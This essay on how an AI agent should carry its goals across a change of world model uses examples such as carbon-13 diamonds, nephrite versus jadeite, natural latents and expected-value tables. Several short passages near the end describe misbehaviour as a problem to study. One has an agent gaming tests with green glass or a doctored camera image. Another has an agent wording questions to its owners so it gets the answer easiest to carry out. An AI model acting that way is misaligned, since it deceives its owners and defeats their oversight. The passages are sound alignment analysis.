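Armstrong doubts that any formula can solve the problem by itself. He imagines engineers who train an agent to make diamonds. They show it carbon-12 in the form of diamond, which is good, and carbon-12 in other forms and other elements, which are bad. The agent then gets hold of some carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12, and value it in the form of diamond, or like another element, and never value it. Both rules fit all the training examples. Armstrong concludes that any method that gives an answer must have added an assumption of its own. (About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so a real agent would probably have been using some all along.)

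*Ontology identification* measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Carbon-13 qualifies if a carbon atom is any atom with six protons, but the designers would then have supplied the missing assumption themselves, by choosing protons over atomic weight. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* adds that we may not know what protons ultimately consist of, and that even if we did, we might not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model.

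The agent could instead adopt the simplest rule that fits its examples. Scientists also favour simple hypotheses, but later observations can show that a hypothesis is wrong. No observation of a carbon-13 diamond would show whether the agent should have made it.

Armstrong thinks that three kinds of further information can help:

- *A larger goal.* If the diamond is for a wedding ring, the agent can ask whether carbon-13 would serve as well.
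- *Other goals.* An agent that also loves beauty has some reason to include carbon-13, and one obsessed with purity has some reason to exclude it.
- *Preferences about extension.* The agent or its designers may have views on how its goals should change when its model does.

In his AXRP interview, Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several possible ones. His conclusion about carbon-13 is right for an agent that has only its examples. People who want diamonds usually have reasons, and the case is easier for an agent that knows them.

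An agent without this information might behave strangely. Pärnpuu reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a diamond-maker with a goal stated in terms of atoms might treat evidence of smaller particles as an illusion, and so act for the sake of other possible worlds where atoms were fundamental.

### When a concept carries over

People state their values in their own concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* concludes that an AI system pursuing those values must connect its goals to matching concepts, not just track which words people use. So it helps to know when one world model is certain to contain a concept from another.

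Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. They explain the connection between the two with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Alice can represent an old theory and Bob a new one. Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out her latent variable, Λ, from Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. She has one if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

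- *Mediation.* For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it meets both conditions. To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. This is allowed, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, she must be able to work out Λ from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂.

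Temperature is a good example. Two separate portions of gas in a container have the same temperature, so you can learn it from either one. Once you know it, the detailed state of one portion tells you almost nothing more about the other. De Blanc worried about an agent that learned classical physics and had to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the agent defined temperature by the movement of atoms, it would find no clearly defined atoms in quantum physics. But if temperature is a natural latent, the agent can recover it from any new theory that explains how the portions of gas are related and makes the same predictions about them.

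The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does it again. The two answers usually agree, and the theorem shows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

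Jade meets the conditions only for people who do not distinguish nephrite from jadeite. Suppose half the green pebbles in a river are nephrite and half are jadeite, and a carver breaks each pebble in two. If she notices only colour and toughness, "this pebble is jade" may explain everything that the two pieces have in common. If she also weighs them, it no longer does, because the density of one piece reveals which mineral the other is. "Jade" leaves out one bit of information that the pieces share, or about 0.47 bits if nine pebbles in ten are nephrite, so mediation fails. Redundancy still holds, since either piece shows that the pebble was jade. By another of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, any variable that fully explains the connection between the pieces also determines whether the pebble was jade. The carver can keep using the old concept, but it predicts less than the two new ones.

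The guarantee covers only cases where Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If both are certain that all carbon is carbon-12, their concepts of diamond can match perfectly and still differ over carbon-13. Finding an old concept in a new model also doesn't show that the agent should keep valuing it.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a further weakness, which appears when the agents' predictions are only approximately the same. This matters here because a finer model usually makes some different predictions, which is why an agent adopts it. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers some help with mixed samples. If a latent variable stays natural whatever the proportions in the mixture, it is approximately natural for each ingredient. A concept of jade that worked equally well whatever share of the stones came from Burma would therefore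 work for nephrite and jadeite separately.

Some natural latents involve chance, so they are not exact functions of the observations. *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) proves that whenever such a latent exists approximately, so does one that is an exact function, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Other contributors later reduced the factor to 96. That is still too large for a yes-or-no concept such as jade, which carries at most one bit of information, because an original error of 0.01 bits would guarantee only that the new error is at most 0.96 bits. Tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

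Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends these ideas to many concepts at once. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* gives the example of points that fall into four clusters, which form two larger groups. If a single point is enough to identify both its cluster and its group, agents who organise the data as efficiently as possible should form matching concepts at both levels. Agents might likewise agree on jade as a group and on nephrite and jadeite as clusters within it.

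### A split: six kilos or nine

Suppose an agent values jade at 10 per kilogram and has gathered only nephrite. It can now choose between 6 kg of nephrite and 9 kg of jadeite. It considers three rules and has a credence, or degree of belief, that each is what its owner would want.

| Rule | Credence | 6 kg of nephrite | 9 kg of jadeite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both minerals count | 0.5 | 60 | 90 |
| Only the original mineral counts | 0.3 | 60 | 0 |
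| Jadeite counts half | 0.2 | 60 | 45 |
| Expected value | | 60 | 54 |

The expected value of the jadeite is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 45 = 54, so the agent should take the nephrite, even though the jadeite is worth more under the rule the agent thinks most likely.

If the agent could first learn which rule is right, it would take the jadeite under "both minerals count" and the nephrite otherwise. Its expected value would be

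0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 75.

Learning the rule is therefore worth up to 15. The agent can gain all of this with one question, "Do both minerals count equally?", because the other two rules lead to the same choice. If the person answering is right only 80% of the time, the question is worth 7.8.

These sums assume that a unit of value means the same under every rule. The table sets the scale by valuing a kilogram of nephrite at 10 throughout. But if only nephrite counts, jade is scarcer than the agent thought, and perhaps each kilogram should count for more. The agent could instead rescale the rules so that the gap in value between the two lots is the same size under each. The jadeite lot is then better under the first rule, which has a weight of 0.5, and the nephrite lot is better under the other two, which have a combined weight of 0.5, so the lots tie. The agent needs a reason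 to prefer one scale, and it cannot get that reason from mineralogy.

The calculations also assume that there is a correct rule to learn. If "jade" partially referred to each of two candidates, as Field thought Newton's "mass" did, and the owner has no settled preference between them, then there is no correct rule for the agent to have credences about. The owner can still choose a rule, but the agent cannot discover that choice in advance.

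London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a more general result about thinking before choosing. An agent splits a coarse option, such as "buy jade", into finer ones that it had not distinguished. They assume that its present value for the coarse option equals the value that it expects to give the option after splitting it:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the finer options, q is the probability of the first given that A happens, and E means the expected value. If the agent thinks that u₁ and u₂ may differ, splitting its best option before choosing has a positive expected value, because it can then pick the better part. For example, if jade was worth 10 as an even mixture and the two minerals turn out to be worth 12 and 8, it gains 2 by choosing the first. When thinking has a cost and each further split is expected to help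 less, the agent should continue until the expected gain falls below the cost.

Their assumption is reasonable for someone who already suspects that an option has unexamined parts, but it does not fit the jade table. In the table, jadeite has an expected value of 6 per kilogram, so an even mixture is worth 8, although the agent used to value all jade at 10. The discovery lowered the average value, which the assumption rules out. The calculation that gave 15 does not depend on the assumption.

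### A merge: three, five or eight

The islanders' murr and tel turned out to be the same compound. Suppose an agent valued murr, the powder, at 3 per kilogram and tel, the crystal, at 5. The chemistry alone does not determine how much the agent should value a kilogram of the compound.

- *3* is right if the extra value of tel rested on a mistake. Perhaps the agent believed that tel protected its wearer from drowning.
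- *5* is right if the agent had overlooked something about murr, for example that anyone can dissolve it and grow crystals as good as tel at no cost.
- *8* is right if the two values were for separate benefits and one kilogram can provide both. An islander might wear the crystal for years and then grind it up to cure fish. If the compound can serve only one purpose, adding the values counts the same kilogram twice.
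- *An average* is right if 3 and 5 were two rough estimates of the same thing. If both were equally reliable, the best estimate is 4. If the second had twice the typical error of the first, it should have a quarter of the weight, which gives (3 + 0.25 × 5) / 1.25 = 3.4.

A stochastic map like de Blanc's always averages the old values. If it sends the compound to "murr" with probability p and to "tel" with probability 1 − p, the new value is 3p + 5(1 − p), which can never be 8. The only basis it gives the agent for choosing p is how closely the compound behaves like each of the old substances.

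Keeping both values can be sensible too. Rubies and sapphires are the same mineral, but buyers who care about colour have no reason to price them alike. Keeping both is a mistake if the agent cares about nothing that distinguishes the stones. A trader could then sell the agent a kilogram as tel for 5, buy the same kilogram back as murr for 3, and repeat the trade.

### Five policies

An agent's designers could adopt a general policy for such cases. The table shows what five policies imply for an agent that has gathered only nephrite and carbon-12 diamonds.

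| Policy | Jadeite | Carbon-13 diamond | Murr and tel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow microstructure | exclude | include if elements matter, exclude if isotopes do | one value |
| Follow surface role | include if it looks and carves alike | include | two values |
| Keep two concepts | record separately | record separately | record form as well as compound |
| Ask the people served | as they answer | as they answer | as they answer |
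| Choose by purpose | include for carvings, exclude for a nephrite collection | include for a ring | depends on use |

*Following microstructure* gives the agent a test that is hard to pass with a fake, and suits an owner who wants a particular mineral. But the agent has to know which level of structure matters. The dispute over heavy water was about this, and Arbital's question about what lies beneath protons shows that the agent may face the same choice again. Even when the level is settled, a carver may not care about structure at that level.

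If the agent *follows surface role* instead, it will keep providing whatever people noticed and used. But a capable agent will look for the easiest way to pass the tests for that role. Green glass might satisfy a test of colour, and a doctored camera image would satisfy an agent that valued only what it saw. De Blanc rejects goals defined by inputs for this reason, since designers care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. Adding more tests helps, but some hidden differences show up only after the harm is done, as when someone fills a fish tank with heavy water.

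*Keeping two concepts* loses no information and lets the agent reverse its decision later, but it does not settle how much the agent should value each one. An agent that labels nephrite and jadeite separately still has to choose between 6 kg of one and 9 kg of the other.

The agent could try to find out by *asking the people it serves*, but they may never have considered the question, and in the Twin Earth experiments people's answers varied with the wording and the setting. An agent that chooses the wording could therefore get the answer that is easiest for it to carry out. Several owners may also disagree, and the agent would then need a rule for combining their answers, which asking each of them about jade would not provide.

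*Choosing by purpose* works best when jade is a means to something else. It handles the carbon-13 ring easily, and it explains why a carver and a mineral collector should get different stones. It fails for someone who values jade for its own sake, because there is no further purpose to consult. The purpose itself can also be ambiguous. An agent that gathers jade to honour the owner's ancestors may find that "honour" covers several things the owner never distinguished.

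The policies can be partly combined. An agent could record the two minerals separately, choose by purpose where it knows the purpose, and ask when the answer is worth more than the trouble of getting it. In the jade example, it should ask if the trouble of getting a reliable answer is less than 15. If nobody is available to ask, it can take the nephrite, which is worth 60 under all three rules.
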